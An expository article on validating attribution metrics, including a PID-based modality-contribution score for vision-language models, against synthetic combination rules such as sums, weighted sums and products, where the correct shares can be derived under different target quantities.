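# Testing an attribution metric on synthetic combination rules with known contributions

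## How the test works, and a published five-rule example

An attribution metric assigns each input of a system a number for its influence on the system's output. The inputs can be single variables, such as age and income in a credit-scoring model, or groups of variables. Much recent work concerns vision-language models, which are neural networks that take a picture together with a text. Their inputs are usually grouped by modality, with the whole picture as one input and the whole text as the other. Developers often divide each input's number by the sum of all the numbers to get its contribution share, which might be 55 percent for the text and 45 percent for the image.

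It is hard to check whether 55 is the right number because nobody knows the true share. Developers therefore test the metric on outputs they generate from a simple rule, such as a sum, a product, a weighted sum or a logical operation, so that they can work out the shares on paper. If the metric recovers those shares, they take this as a reason to trust it on the real model.

### Why a real model cannot supply the answer

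In the blog post *Testing a Metric Before Trusting It*, Shekhar, who co-developed the metric described below, explains why such a metric is hard to check. People need it only when they don't already know how much the picture contributed to each answer, but without that knowledge they can't tell a correct number from one that merely looks reasonable.

When people mark the parts of a picture that matter, they mark what would matter to people, which may differ from what a network uses. A network that recognises birds may rely partly on the background, so an outline of the bird is not a ground truth for the network. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), a paper on heat maps for image classifiers, makes this argument and describes the ground truth on real datasets as "fundamentally ill-defined". *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau,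 Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the features responsible for the correct label in the world from the features that move the model's prediction. An attribution metric is normally meant to identify the latter, even where the model has learned a spurious shortcut.

A second metric cannot reliably show whether the first is right either. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Direct experiments only partly solve the problem. An experimenter can remove the picture and see how the output changes, but has to put something in its place. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues warn that on natural data the replacement may introduce artifacts or give the model an input outside the range it was trained on.

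With a known rule, the developer can see exactly what the function does with its inputs, but the rule does not define a "share" of the output. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method rests on choices, such as what it means for an input to be absent. These choices remain even when the function is a single line of algebra, so the test has to begin by defining a share.

### The five steps

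1. Fix the target quantity, meaning the exactly defined quantity that the metric is supposed to measure. "Influence" is too vague to check. "The fraction of the output's variance that disappears on average once we learn this input" can be checked.

2. Choose the input distribution and the fusion rule, the known function that turns the inputs into the output. Both matter. Under the rule X1 + X2 the two inputs account for equal parts of the variance only as long as they vary equally. The rule can be quite elaborate: *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) uses eight inputs, each uniform between 0 and 1, and the polynomial 3·x1·x2·x3 + x4 + x5 + x5·x6 + x6·x7·x8, with a little noise on top.

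3. Derive the ground truth, that is, the value of the target quantity under this rule and this distribution. Sometimes there is a formula. In the linear benchmark of *AGOP-IxG* (2026), five of twenty inputs determine which of three classes wins, and the ground truth for an input is its weight times its distance from the mean, taken as an absolute value and divided by the sum of the same products over the five. For the benchmark's other rules the ground truth comes from numerical differentiation of the known function. This is legitimate, but the resulting answer key is a normalised product of gradient and input, and the metric on trial is itself a gradient method. A key built from Shapley values might have ranked the competitors differently.

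4. Run the metric on a finite sample. What runs in practice is an estimator, a computation that approximates the target quantity from data, and it brings errors of its own. Developers also have to decide what system the metric sees. For most of the measures compared in *Null importance* (2026), the predictions came straight from the true function; the experiment in *AGOP-IxG* put a trained network in between.

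5. Compare the metric's output with the ground truth, under a standard of agreement set beforehand. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, use the Pearson correlation between a method's scores and the true Shapley values. That works with many inputs. With only two it is useless, because any two unequal scores correlate with any two unequal true values at exactly plus or minus one. A two-input test needs the shares themselves and a tolerance.

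### Five measures of influence

Write f for the fusion rule, x = (x1, x2) for one particular pair of input values, and x′ for the baseline, the reference value that stands in for an input when it counts as absent. The simplest measure is removal to a baseline. It replaces one input by its baseline and records how far the output drops:

rᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by xᵢ′)

The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly and the other stays put:

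gᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ, evaluated at x

A common variant multiplies the gradient by the input's value, xᵢ·∂f/∂xᵢ, which turns a rate into something closer to a contribution.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. It introduces the inputs one at a time, notes how much each one adds on arrival, and averages over all orders of arrival. Let v(S) be the output when only the inputs in the set S are present. With two inputs there are two orders, and the first input receives

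φ1 = ½·[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½·[v({1,2}) − v({2})]

With d inputs, the gain v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is weighted by |S|!·(d − |S| − 1)!/d!, the probability that exactly the inputs in S come before input i in a random order.

As given here, these three measures describe a single output. The other two describe the whole distribution of outputs, which I write with the capitals X1, X2 and Y.

An input's share of variance is the variance of the expected output given that input, divided by the total variance:

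Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

The numerator is what *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (2024) calls the explanatory power of an input. If Y hardly moves on average as Xᵢ takes different values, the numerator is close to zero. Mutual information, finally, is the amount by which knowledge of an input reduces uncertainty about the output, in bits or nats:

I(Xᵢ; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Xᵢ)

Here H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, and a nat is about 1.44 bits.

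These measures can differ widely even for a simple rule such as Y = X1 + X2², where X1 and X2 are independent draws from the standard normal distribution N(0,1). For the measures that need a single point, this example uses x = (2, 3) and a baseline of zero.

| Measure | X1 | X2 | Share of X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal to baseline | 2 | 9 | 82% |
| Gradient | 1 | 6 | 86% |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 18 | 90% |
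| Shapley value | 2 | 9 | 82% |
| Share of variance | 1/3 | 2/3 | 67% |
| Mutual information | larger by 0.64 nats | smaller | below 50% |

In the last row, variance and information rank the inputs in opposite orders. X2² is small on most draws and very large on a few, and those few contribute heavily to the variance. On a typical draw, though, X1 does more to determine Y. Knowing X1 leaves 0.78 nats of uncertainty in Y (the entropy of X2²), while knowing X2 leaves 1.42 nats (the entropy of X1). A metric that put X2 at 67 percent would be exactly right about variance but wrong about information, however much data it used.

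Tests of this kind predate the current interest in neural networks. Sensitivity analysis is the study of how uncertainty in a computer model's inputs carries over to its output. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) traces the field's variance-based indices to Sobol's work of 1993. When the inputs are independent, the indices, including those for joint effects, add up to one and can be read as proportions of explained variance, as *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) explains. Analysts routinely check their estimators on test functions whose indices have a closed form, usually the Ishigami function, a three-input function built from sines and a fourth power. Machine learning researchers later applied the idea to feature attribution. Liu and colleagues released XAI-Bench, a library that draws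 features from known distributions and computes labels from them with a known function, which makes it possible to compute the conditional expectations behind the true Shapley values. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues review other approaches, including early tabular benchmarks that gave each variable one fixed weight for the whole dataset, and FunnyBirds, a collection of artificial bird pictures from which an experimenter can delete a beak or a wing and observe the classifier's response.

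### Five rules and two Gaussian inputs

The running example comes from a metric for vision-language models, described in *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations*. Padegal Amit, Omkar Mahesh Kashyap, Namitha Rayasam, Nidhi Shekhar and Surabhi Narayan of PES University posted the preprint in November 2025. A version with the same title followed in the FLAIRS conference proceedings in May 2026. Its abstract covers six models, while the preprint had four.

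Their metric works on embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a network represents a text or a picture internally. It treats the text embedding as X1, the image embedding as X2 and the output embedding as Y, and applies partial information decomposition (PID), which splits the information that two inputs carry about an output into four parts:

I(X1, X2; Y) = R + U1 + U2 + S

R is redundant information, which both inputs carry. U1 and U2 are unique information, which only one of them carries, and S is synergy, which appears only when the two are taken together. The contribution share uses two of the four:

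Cᵢ = Uᵢ / (U1 + U2)

This metric is therefore meant to measure a share of unique information. The score excludes redundancy and synergy, so a 50/50 result means that the unique parts are equal, however large or small they are compared with the redundant and synergistic parts.

To compute the score, the developers first sort the continuous embeddings into bins with K-means, which groups nearby points into a chosen number of clusters. This gives X1, X2 and Y finitely many values. They then calculate the joint frequencies of each input with the output. A solver searches all joint distributions that match those frequencies for the one required by the definition of unique information, and that distribution determines the four parts. Shekhar points out that clustering, iterative optimisation and the final division could each introduce a systematic error, and that the synthetic test uses all three.

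For that test, Amit and colleagues draw X1 and X2 independently from N(0,1). They also pass the inputs through independent component analysis, a technique for separating mixed signals, to ensure independence. Because the draws are already independent, this step does little beyond removing the slight correlation that any finite sample shows by chance. They then compute Y under five fusion rules. The test uses no trained network, so there is no need to distinguish what matters in the data from what matters to a model.

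The table sets the shares that Shekhar expects beside the results that Amit and colleagues and Shekhar describe.

| Fusion rule | Expected for X1 | Expected for X2 | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y = X1 + X2 | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% each |
| Y = X1·X2 | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% each |
| Y = X1 + 10·X2 | "Low" | "High" | shift toward X2; X1 still clearly above zero |
| Y = X1 + 100·X2 | "Very low" | "Very high" | X2 close to 100% |
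| Y = X2 | about 0% | about 100% | zero for X1, within numerical tolerance |

Amit and colleagues conclude that the metric "reliably captures true modality influence". They show the results for the weighted rules in a chart, without giving percentages in the text. They don't report the sample size or the number of clusters. Shekhar gives a rule for the number of clusters, the cube root of the sample size, which would mean ten clusters for a thousand samples.

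The two accounts also differ on how the computation ran. The preprint uses the iterative proportional fitting procedure, which repeatedly rescales a table of probabilities until its margins match the observed ones. It runs for at most 50 iterations, each with up to 100 rescaling updates for every bin of the output, and stops early once the changes fall below 10⁻⁸. Shekhar instead names CVXPY, a general-purpose Python package for convex optimisation, with 100 iterations. This is curious because the preprint offers its own procedure as a replacement that needs less computation than general convex solvers, whose computation per iteration can grow with the cube of the number of cells in the table. Shekhar also describes the inputs as vectors, whereas the preprint uses single Gaussian variables. The post refers to six models, as the FLAIRS abstract does, so it may describe a later version of the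 work. Both solvers address the same optimisation problem and should agree if both converge, but anyone repeating the experiment would still have to guess which set-up produced which chart.

The expected values are a more serious issue. Amit and colleagues call the true contributions "analytically known", and the case for the test depends on this claim. Three of the five rows do have numerical values, which can be found without calculation or a definition of unique information. Exchanging X1 and X2 doesn't change their sum or product, so any measure that treats the inputs alike must give them equal contributions on average under both rules. The rule Y = X2 does not use X1, and all five measures defined above give an unused, independent input exactly zero.

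In the weighted sums, the inputs are no longer symmetric, and both contribute. The preprint contains no derivation for these rules, and Shekhar's table describes the contributions only in words. According to the post, the values follow from first principles, with the ratio of U2 to U1 "reflecting the weighting", but it doesn't give the ratio. This is a very loose standard of agreement, because a bar at 75 percent and a bar at 99 percent would both count as high.

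The correct contributions for X1 + 10·X2 and X1 + 100·X2 depend on which quantity is being measured. In the first rule, the coefficients have a ratio of 1:10 and the variances they produce have a ratio of 1:100. Unique information is a different quantity from either.

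## Addition and weighted sums: what share each input should get

In the rule Y = aX1 + bX2, X1 and X2 are independent draws from N(0,1). Plain addition has a = b = 1. The two weighted rules in the test by Amit and colleagues have a = 1, with b = 10 or b = 100. The share X1 should get can be calculated exactly under each of the measures above, but for b = 10 it ranges from 0.2 to 15.5 percent depending on the measure.

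### Scores for one case, and ways of averaging them

Shares are easiest to compute from the gradient. For Y = a·X1 + b·X2, the gradient is a for X1 and b for X2 at every point, so X1's share is |a|/(|a| + |b|), or 1/11 (9.1 percent) for weights 1 and 10. The absolute values matter when a weight is negative. For Y = X1 − 10·X2, the raw gradients sum to −9, and dividing by that sum would give X1 a share of −11 percent and X2 a share of 111 percent.

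For the Shapley value, take one case x = (x1, x2) and a baseline of zero, which is also the mean of both inputs. If X1 arrives first, the output moves from 0 to a·x1. If X1 arrives second, the output moves from b·x2 to a·x1 + b·x2, which is again a gain of a·x1. The average over the two orders is therefore

φ1 = ½·a·x1 + ½·a·x1 = a·x1

and in the same way φ2 = b·x2. Removal to the baseline and gradient times input give these two numbers as well.

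Each score describes a single case, so the input with the smaller weight can score higher. At x = (2, 0.1) with weights 1 and 10, X1 scores 2 and X2 scores 1, so X1 gets 67 percent. |X1| exceeds 10·|X2| with probability (2/π)·arctan(1/10), or 6.3 percent, so anyone who spot-checks a correct metric on individual cases will regularly see the input with the smaller weight score higher.

Calculating a share for the whole rule requires averaging over cases, and the order of operations affects the result. Averaging the signed scores fails because a·X1 and b·X2 both have an expected value of zero, which makes the share 0/0. Taking absolute values before averaging works. The mean of |X| for a standard normal variable is √(2/π), about 0.80, so the absolute scores average 0.80·|a| and 0.80·|b|. The common factor cancels, and X1 again gets 1/11.

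Taking absolute values after averaging produces noise. Over n cases, the mean of X1 is normal with standard deviation 1/√n, and the mean of 10·X2 is normal with standard deviation 10/√n. The √n cancels in the share, so the share varies as much from run to run as it does from case to case, however large n is. With equal weights, X1's share would fall outside 25 to 75 percent in 41 percent of runs, so a sound metric could fail on plain addition for this reason alone.

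Another option is to compute the share within each case and then average the shares. Let k = |b/a| and r = |X2|/|X1|. X1's share in a case is 1/(1 + k·r), the ratio r has the density 2/(π(1 + r²)), and integrating gives

average share of X1 = [1 + (2/π)·k·ln k] / (1 + k²)

For k = 10 this is 15.5 percent, which is higher than 9.1 percent because cases where both scores are small count as much as cases where X2 changes the output a lot.

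The same choice comes up within an input that is a group of variables. Suppose the text consists of 100 independent standard normal features with weight 1, and the picture consists of one such feature with weight 10. Each modality then adds a normal variable with standard deviation 10 to the output. If we sum the scores within each modality and then take absolute values, the result is 50/50. If we take the absolute value of each feature's score and then sum, the text gets 100/110, or 91 percent, only because it has more features. MM-SHAP, an earlier contribution metric for vision-language models, uses the second procedure. Amit and colleagues describe it as aggregating absolute Shapley contributions for each modality.

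### Variance and information

Because the inputs are independent, Var(Y) = a² + b². Once we know X1, the expected output is a·X1, and this has variance a². The share of variance is thus

Var(E[Y | X1]) / Var(Y) = a² / (a² + b²)

which is 1/101, or 0.99 percent, for weights 1 and 10. In sensitivity analysis this is the first-order Sobol' index. There is also a total index, which adds the joint effects in which an input takes part. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (2018) points out that the two coincide for a linear model because it has no interactions, so the choice between them makes no difference here.

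Squaring the Shapley scores before averaging also gives X1 a share of a²/(a² + b²), since the mean of (a·X1)² is a². The Shapley effect, which divides the variance of the output among the inputs instead of dividing one output value, gives the same share when the inputs are independent. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* contains the formula for a linear rule with Gaussian inputs, which reduces to this share under independence. "We tested against Shapley values" is an incomplete description of an answer key, because the mean absolute Shapley value gives X1 9.1 percent and the Shapley effect gives it 0.99 percent.

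Mutual information takes one more step. A normal variable with variance s² has entropy ½·ln(2πe·s²). Before we know anything, Y has variance a² + b². Once we know X1, only b·X2 is still uncertain, with variance b². Subtracting the two entropies gives

I(X1; Y) = ½·ln(2πe(a² + b²)) − ½·ln(2πe·b²) = ½·ln(1 + a²/b²)

and exchanging a and b gives I(X2; Y) = ½·ln(1 + b²/a²). For weights 1 and 10 these are ½·ln 1.01 = 0.0050 nats and ½·ln 101 = 2.308 nats, so X1's share is 0.22 percent. Standard deviations make the gap easier to picture. Y has a standard deviation of 10.05. Knowing X1 brings this down to 10, which is hardly an improvement, whereas knowing X2 brings it down to 1. Mutual information is the logarithm of those two ratios.

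| Target quantity | X1's share in general | Weights 1 and 1 | Weights 1 and 10 | Weights 1 and 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of case-by-case shares | [1 + (2/π)·k·ln k]/(1 + k²), k = \|b/a\| | 50% | 15.5% | 2.9% |
| Gradient (the weight itself) | \|a\|/(\|a\| + \|b\|) | 50% | 9.1% | 0.99% |
| Mean absolute Shapley value | \|a\|/(\|a\| + \|b\|) | 50% | 9.1% | 0.99% |
| Share of variance | a²/(a² + b²) | 50% | 0.99% | 0.010% |
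| Mutual information | I(X1;Y)/[I(X1;Y) + I(X2;Y)] | 50% | 0.22% | 0.0011% |

The last row is a share of the sum of two separate scores, not of all the information in Y. The two inputs together determine Y exactly, so that total is infinite when Y is continuous. The metric of Amit and colleagues is based on unique information, which must be derived separately.

Plain addition cannot distinguish these quantities, because the rule is symmetric and all of them equal 50 percent. The weighted sums do separate them, by a factor of about 40 between the second row and the last at weights 1 and 10, but only if the developer writes down a number beforehand. Shekhar's "Low" for X1, for example, fits every entry in that column. The value 0.99 percent appears twice in the table, as the right answer for a metric of weights at weights 1 and 100 and for a metric of variance at weights 1 and 10.

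The preprint's chart shows X1 clearly above zero at weights 1 and 10. On an axis from 0 to 100 percent, that fits a share of 9.1 percent far better than 0.22 percent. This is odd for a metric based on information, but binning and sampling error could explain it.

### Weight and scale

Suppose that both weights are 1 but X2 has a standard deviation of 10. Each input affects the output only through its product with its weight, and for X2 that product has the same distribution as 10·X2 had before. X1's share is therefore again 9.1 percent by mean absolute Shapley value, 0.99 percent by variance and 0.22 percent by mutual information. In general, with standard deviations σ1 and σ2, the same formulas hold with a·σ1 in place of a and b·σ2 in place of b. The raw gradient is the exception, because it stays at 1 for both inputs and so gives X1 a share of 50 percent.

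For most purposes this is a drawback of the raw gradient. If someone records a length in millimetres instead of centimetres, its values grow tenfold, so its weight must shrink tenfold to keep the output the same. The gradient shrinks by the same factor, although only the unit has changed. Analysts correct for this in linear models by multiplying each coefficient by the standard deviation of its input and dividing by that of the output. The result is the standardised regression coefficient, and *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (2014) uses its square as the variance-based index. For weights 1 and 10 the standardised coefficients are 1/√101 and 10/√101, and their squares are the 0.99 and 99.01 percent found above.

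*Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* notes that the means and the constant term play no role in variance-based analysis. They do matter for scores that compare an input with a fixed baseline. If X1 has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, while the rule is still X1 + 10·X2 and the baseline is still zero, replacing X1 by zero changes the output by about 10 on average, and replacing X2 changes it by 7.98. X1's share therefore rises to 56 percent, although X1 still accounts for 0.99 percent of the variance. Moving the baseline to the mean returns X1's share to 9.1 percent. The five-rule test hides this difference because both inputs have a mean of zero.

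### Sums of nonlinear functions

Most of the derivation carries over to additively separable functions, Y = g1(X1) + g2(X2), where g1 and g2 can be curves of any shape. The output changes by g1(x1) − g1(x1′) whether X1 arrives first or second, because the g2 terms cancel. The Shapley value and removal to a baseline therefore still agree exactly. If the inputs are independent, X1's share of the variance is Var(g1(X1)) / [Var(g1(X1)) + Var(g2(X2))]. Mutual information no longer has a simple general formula.

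Here the gradient scores differ from the others. For example, if g1(x) = sin x and the baseline is zero, an input of π/2 contributes 1 to the output. But the curve is flat at its peak, so the gradient and gradient times input are both 0. Integrated Gradients avoids this problem by averaging the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplying by the distance. The average slope times the distance is the total rise, which for an additive function is exactly g1(x1) − g1(x1′).

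The baseline also needs more care than in the linear case, because for a curve the output at the mean input generally differs from the mean output. For example, if g2(x) = x², X2 is standard normal and x2 = 0.5, then X2 contributes +0.25 relative to the output at the mean input, which is 0, and −0.75 relative to the mean output, which is 1. Both values are correct for their own definition, even though their signs are opposite.

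In the rule X1 + X2² from the introduction, variance and information give X2 different shares, and the mean absolute contribution from zero gives it yet another, 56 percent (1 for X2 against 0.80 for X1). So when a function is curved, the target quantities can give different shares even if both weights are 1.

### A climate benchmark with 458 inputs

With additive functions, the true contributions are also no harder to derive for hundreds of inputs than for two. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, used this to build a test that resembles climate prediction. Their inputs are maps of sea surface temperature, given as departures from the seasonal norm on a grid of 458 points. They drew a million artificial maps from a normal distribution with the correlations found in real observations. Each grid point has its own function,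 which passes through zero and consists of straight segments that meet at five break points. Neighbouring points have similar functions. The output is the sum of all 458 functions. With a baseline of zero, the true contribution of a point is the value of its function. Correlation between neighbouring inputs does not change these contributions, though it would complicate a definition based on variance.

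The developers then trained a network with six hidden layers on 900,000 of the maps and kept 100,000 for testing. The network explained just over 99 percent of the variance of the output on the test maps. A linear regression explained 65 percent, which confirms that the rule is far from linear. For each test map, they computed the correlation across the grid between an attribution method's scores and the true contributions.

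| Method | What it computes | Average correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | slope of the output at the input | about 0 |
| Smooth Gradient | average slope over noisy copies of the input | about 0 |
| Input times gradient | slope multiplied by the input | about 0.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | average slope from the baseline, multiplied by the distance | about 0.8 |
| Occlusion-1 | change in the output when one input becomes zero | about 0.8 |
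| Layer-wise relevance propagation, z rule | the prediction, split up backwards through the layers | about 0.8 |

The gradient's two zeros result from the answer key, which lists contributions rather than slopes, and don't show that the gradient estimates slopes poorly. If a point's function were a straight line with slope β, its gradient would be β and its contribution β·x. The temperature departure x is negative as often as it is positive, so the gradient doesn't indicate the sign of the contribution, and the correlation averages out near zero. Mamalakis and colleagues therefore distinguish sensitivity from attribution and say that gradients may suit sensitivity. If the key had listed the true slopes, the gradient would presumably have ranked first and input times gradient near the bottom.

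The 0.8 is harder to interpret. Occlusion-1 would return every true contribution exactly and score 1 if it were applied to the rule itself, and so would Integrated Gradients with enough steps. Their scores must fall short because the trained network differs from the rule, and it can differ a lot even when its predictions are nearly perfect. When the developers applied input times gradient to the linear regression, the average correlation fell to about 0.55. So for methods that are exact on additive functions, the benchmark mostly measures how well the model has learned the rule.

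An additive test is more informative about methods whose errors come from the method itself. One variant of relevance propagation passes back only the positive signals inside the network, so it gives every input the sign of the prediction. In one test map with a positive output, it marked the whole Atlantic as a positive contributor, although the true contributions there were negative. Nobody could have established this error from a real climate map, because the true contributions would be unknown.

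In a follow-up, *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) applied the same principle to images. They trained a convolutional network to decide whether circular or square frames cover more pixels. The ground truth is a sum in which each circle pixel contributes a positive unit toward the answer "circles" and each square pixel contributes a negative unit. They note that this ground truth is valid when the baseline is a blank image. Images normally contain both shapes, so the task shows whether a method confuses positive and negative contributions.

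### Additive methods on additive models

Many popular attribution methods return scores that are supposed to add up to the model's output, so an additive model ought to be their easiest case. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, tested five such methods on 2,000 randomly generated formulas with between 2 and 1,024 inputs. They drew each input independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. Up to 95 percent of a formula's inputs were null inputs, meaning the formula did not use them. Many formulas also contained terms that combined two or three inputs.

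Carmichael and Scheirer convert the scores of different methods into contributions to the output before comparing them, because the raw scores measure different quantities. LIME fits a linear model to the neighbourhood of one case, but standardises the inputs first, so under a linear rule in which X2 has coefficient b, its coefficient for X2 is b·σ2, where σ2 is the standard deviation of X2. SHAP approximates Shapley values relative to the mean output, so its score is b·(x2 − μ2), where μ2 is the mean of X2. Two earlier evaluations used the coefficients of the linear rule as the true contributions for both methods, so a perfect SHAP score would have counted as an error. *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2021), an earlier version of the work, also objects to a framework by Guidotti that takes gradients as the ground truth. An input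 with a negative gradient can make a positive contribution, as X2 does under Y = X1 − 10·X2 when x2 is below zero.

They measure error by cosine distance, which compares the direction of two lists of scores. It is 0 if the lists are proportional, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. Besides using formulas, they trained additive models on real data about house prices, reoffending and credit, as well as an image network on handwritten digits. They took the true contributions from the additive parts of the trained models, so these contributions match the model being tested exactly, unlike in the climate benchmark.

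| Method | Formulas it could process | Cosine distance, tabular models | Cosine distance, digit network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 91% | 0.000 to 0.003 | 0.049 |
| SHAPR (SHAP for dependent inputs) | 40% | 0.111 to 0.209 | 0.175 |
| LIME | 39% | 0.062 to 0.949 | 0.253 |
| PDP (partial dependence) | 82% | 0.278 to 0.821 | 0.660 |
| MAPLE (local linear fit guided by decision trees) | 80% | 0.270 to 0.962 | 0.318 |

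SHAP also came closest to the true contributions on the generated formulas. Every method's error grew with the number of inputs and with the number and size of the joint terms. The curves for LIME need some caution because it failed on most of the formulas. It seems to improve with many inputs, but only because the formulas it could still process were simpler.

PDP's error is surprising because partial dependence is the average output as one input varies, which for an additive model equals the true function of that input plus a constant. Carmichael and Scheirer's conversions cover the other four methods but not this constant, so an offset may account for part of PDP's error. If so, it would be the same kind of mismatch that they corrected for SHAP.

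A small cosine distance can also hide large errors in the minor inputs. The lists (1, 10) and (1, 100) have a cosine distance of only 0.004, yet the first input's share is 9.1 percent in the first list and 0.99 percent in the second. SHAP's results are probably as good as they look, since its scores and the converted answer key use the same definition. But on the rule X1 + 10·X2, a test that accepted any distance below 0.01 could not distinguish a metric of weights from a metric of variance.

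When a formula contains a joint term, Carmichael and Scheirer pool the inputs it connects and compare only the totals, without deciding how much of the term belongs to each input. In the formula x1 + exp(x4) + log(x1·x4) + x4/x1, the last two terms depend on both x1 and x4, so a method passes if its scores for these two inputs have the right sum, even if it assigns the whole amount to the wrong input.

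## Multiplication: how a joint effect is divided between inputs

The output of the rule Y = X1·X2 contains an interaction, a part that is not a sum of functions of single inputs. For example, if X1 and X2 are the width and height of a rectangle, no part of its area comes from the width alone. A metric that returns one number per input therefore needs a way to divide this joint effect between the inputs. Sums have no interaction, so a metric can pass every additive test even if it divides joint effects badly or not at all.

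### One product at (2, 3)

| Measure | X1 | X2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Removal to zero | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Shapley value, baseline (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Shapley value, baseline (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The gradient of X1 is 3 because the rectangle is 3 metres high, so a little extra width adds three times as much area. The gradient of X2 is 2 because the rectangle is 2 metres wide. Each input's gradient is the value of the other input, so the smaller input gets the larger score.

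Gradient times input credits each input with the full output of 6 (2·3 for X1 and 3·2 for X2). Removal to zero gives the same scores, since setting either input to zero takes the output from 6 to 0. Each method's scores add up to 12 because the joint effect is counted once for each input. With three factors, they would add up to three times the output. Converting the scores to shares hides this overcounting, because 6 and 6 become 50/50 just as 3 and 3 do.

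The Shapley value counts the joint effect once. From a baseline of (0, 0), the input set first contributes nothing, because the other is still zero, and the input set second contributes the full 6. Each input is set first in one of the two orders, so each gets ½·0 + ½·6 = 3.

Integrated gradients arrives at 3 by a different route. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the score of input i as

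IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t·(x − x′)) dt

where t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. On the way from (0, 0) to (2, 3), the inputs are 2t and 3t, so the gradient of X1 is 3t. Its average over the path is 1.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 3. For X2 the average gradient is 1 and the distance is 3, which again gives 3. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that these scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property they call completeness. Shapley values have it too.

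### What the baseline changes

With a baseline of (1, 1), the starting point is a square of 1 by 1 that grows to 2 by 3. Widening it by 1 metre at its original height adds 1 square metre. Raising it by 2 metres at its original width adds 2. That leaves a corner of 1 by 2, which exists only because the rectangle grew in both directions. In general, for a baseline of (b1, b2),

x1·x2 − b1·b2 = b2·(x1 − b1) + b1·(x2 − b2) + (x1 − b1)·(x2 − b2)

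The Shapley value gives each input its own strip and half the corner. X1 gets 1 + 1 = 2 and X2 gets 2 + 1 = 3, for a total of 6 − 1 = 5. With a baseline of (0, 0), there are no strips and the corner is the whole rectangle. The share of a product that counts as interaction therefore depends on the baseline.

Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the output at the baseline is close to zero. For a product, many baselines pass this check, because the output is zero wherever either input is zero. At the input (2, 3), the scores for X1 and X2 are 3 and 3 from the baseline (0, 0), 4 and 2 from (0, 1), and 6 and 0 from (0, 3). Each pair adds up to 6, but X1's share ranges from 50 to 100 percent.

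A developer can also avoid choosing a single baseline. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes a variant that draws the baseline at random from a distribution and averages the resulting scores. For the product, strip plus half the corner simplifies to

φ1 = (x1 − b1)·(x2 + b2)/2

If b1 and b2 are independent, the average of this expression equals its value at their means. So for a product of independent inputs, averaging over random baselines gives the same result as using the mean as the baseline, except that the developer must choose a distribution instead of a single baseline.

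### A rule that separates integrated gradients from Shapley values

The two methods agree in the table because both use the midpoint of b2 and x2. Integrated gradients averages the gradient with respect to X1 along the straight path, where it changes steadily from b2 to x2. The Shapley value averages only the two ends, b2 when X1 arrives first and x2 when it arrives second. The methods agree from every baseline, and also for products of more than two different inputs. A developer who tested an implementation of integrated gradients against Shapley values on X1·X2 would see perfect agreement but couldn't tell which of the two quantities the code computes.

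The Shapley value and integrated gradients give different results when one input is squared. Under Y = X1²·X2, the output at (2, 3) is 12. From a baseline of zero, the input added first contributes nothing, so the Shapley value gives each input 6. Along the integrated gradients path (2t, 3t), the gradient of X1 is 2·(2t)·(3t) = 12t², which averages 4, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 8. The gradient of X2 is (2t)² = 4t², which averages 4/3, and multiplying by 3 gives 4. Integrated gradients therefore splits the output 2/3 to 1/3, in proportion to the exponents, at every point where the output is not zero. Under X1⁹·X2, it would give X1 90 percent, while the Shapley value would still give it 50 percent.

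The exponent doesn't affect how the Shapley value divides the joint effect, because the Shapley value evaluates the function only where each input is at its actual value or its baseline. At those four points, X1²·X2 has the same values as any other function that is 12 when both inputs are present and zero otherwise. Integrated gradients uses the points between the baseline and the actual values. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, show that for smooth enough functions, and under a continuity condition, a gradient-based method's attributions for single terms of this kind determine all its other attributions. Powers and products are therefore unusually informative test rules for such methods.

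The correct split is a matter of definition. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to x1, because x1 is the smaller input all along the path from the baseline. The Shapley value attributes ½ to each input, because the minimum stays at zero until both inputs have changed from the baseline. Although they are proposing integrated gradients, they call a preference between these results "somewhat subjective".

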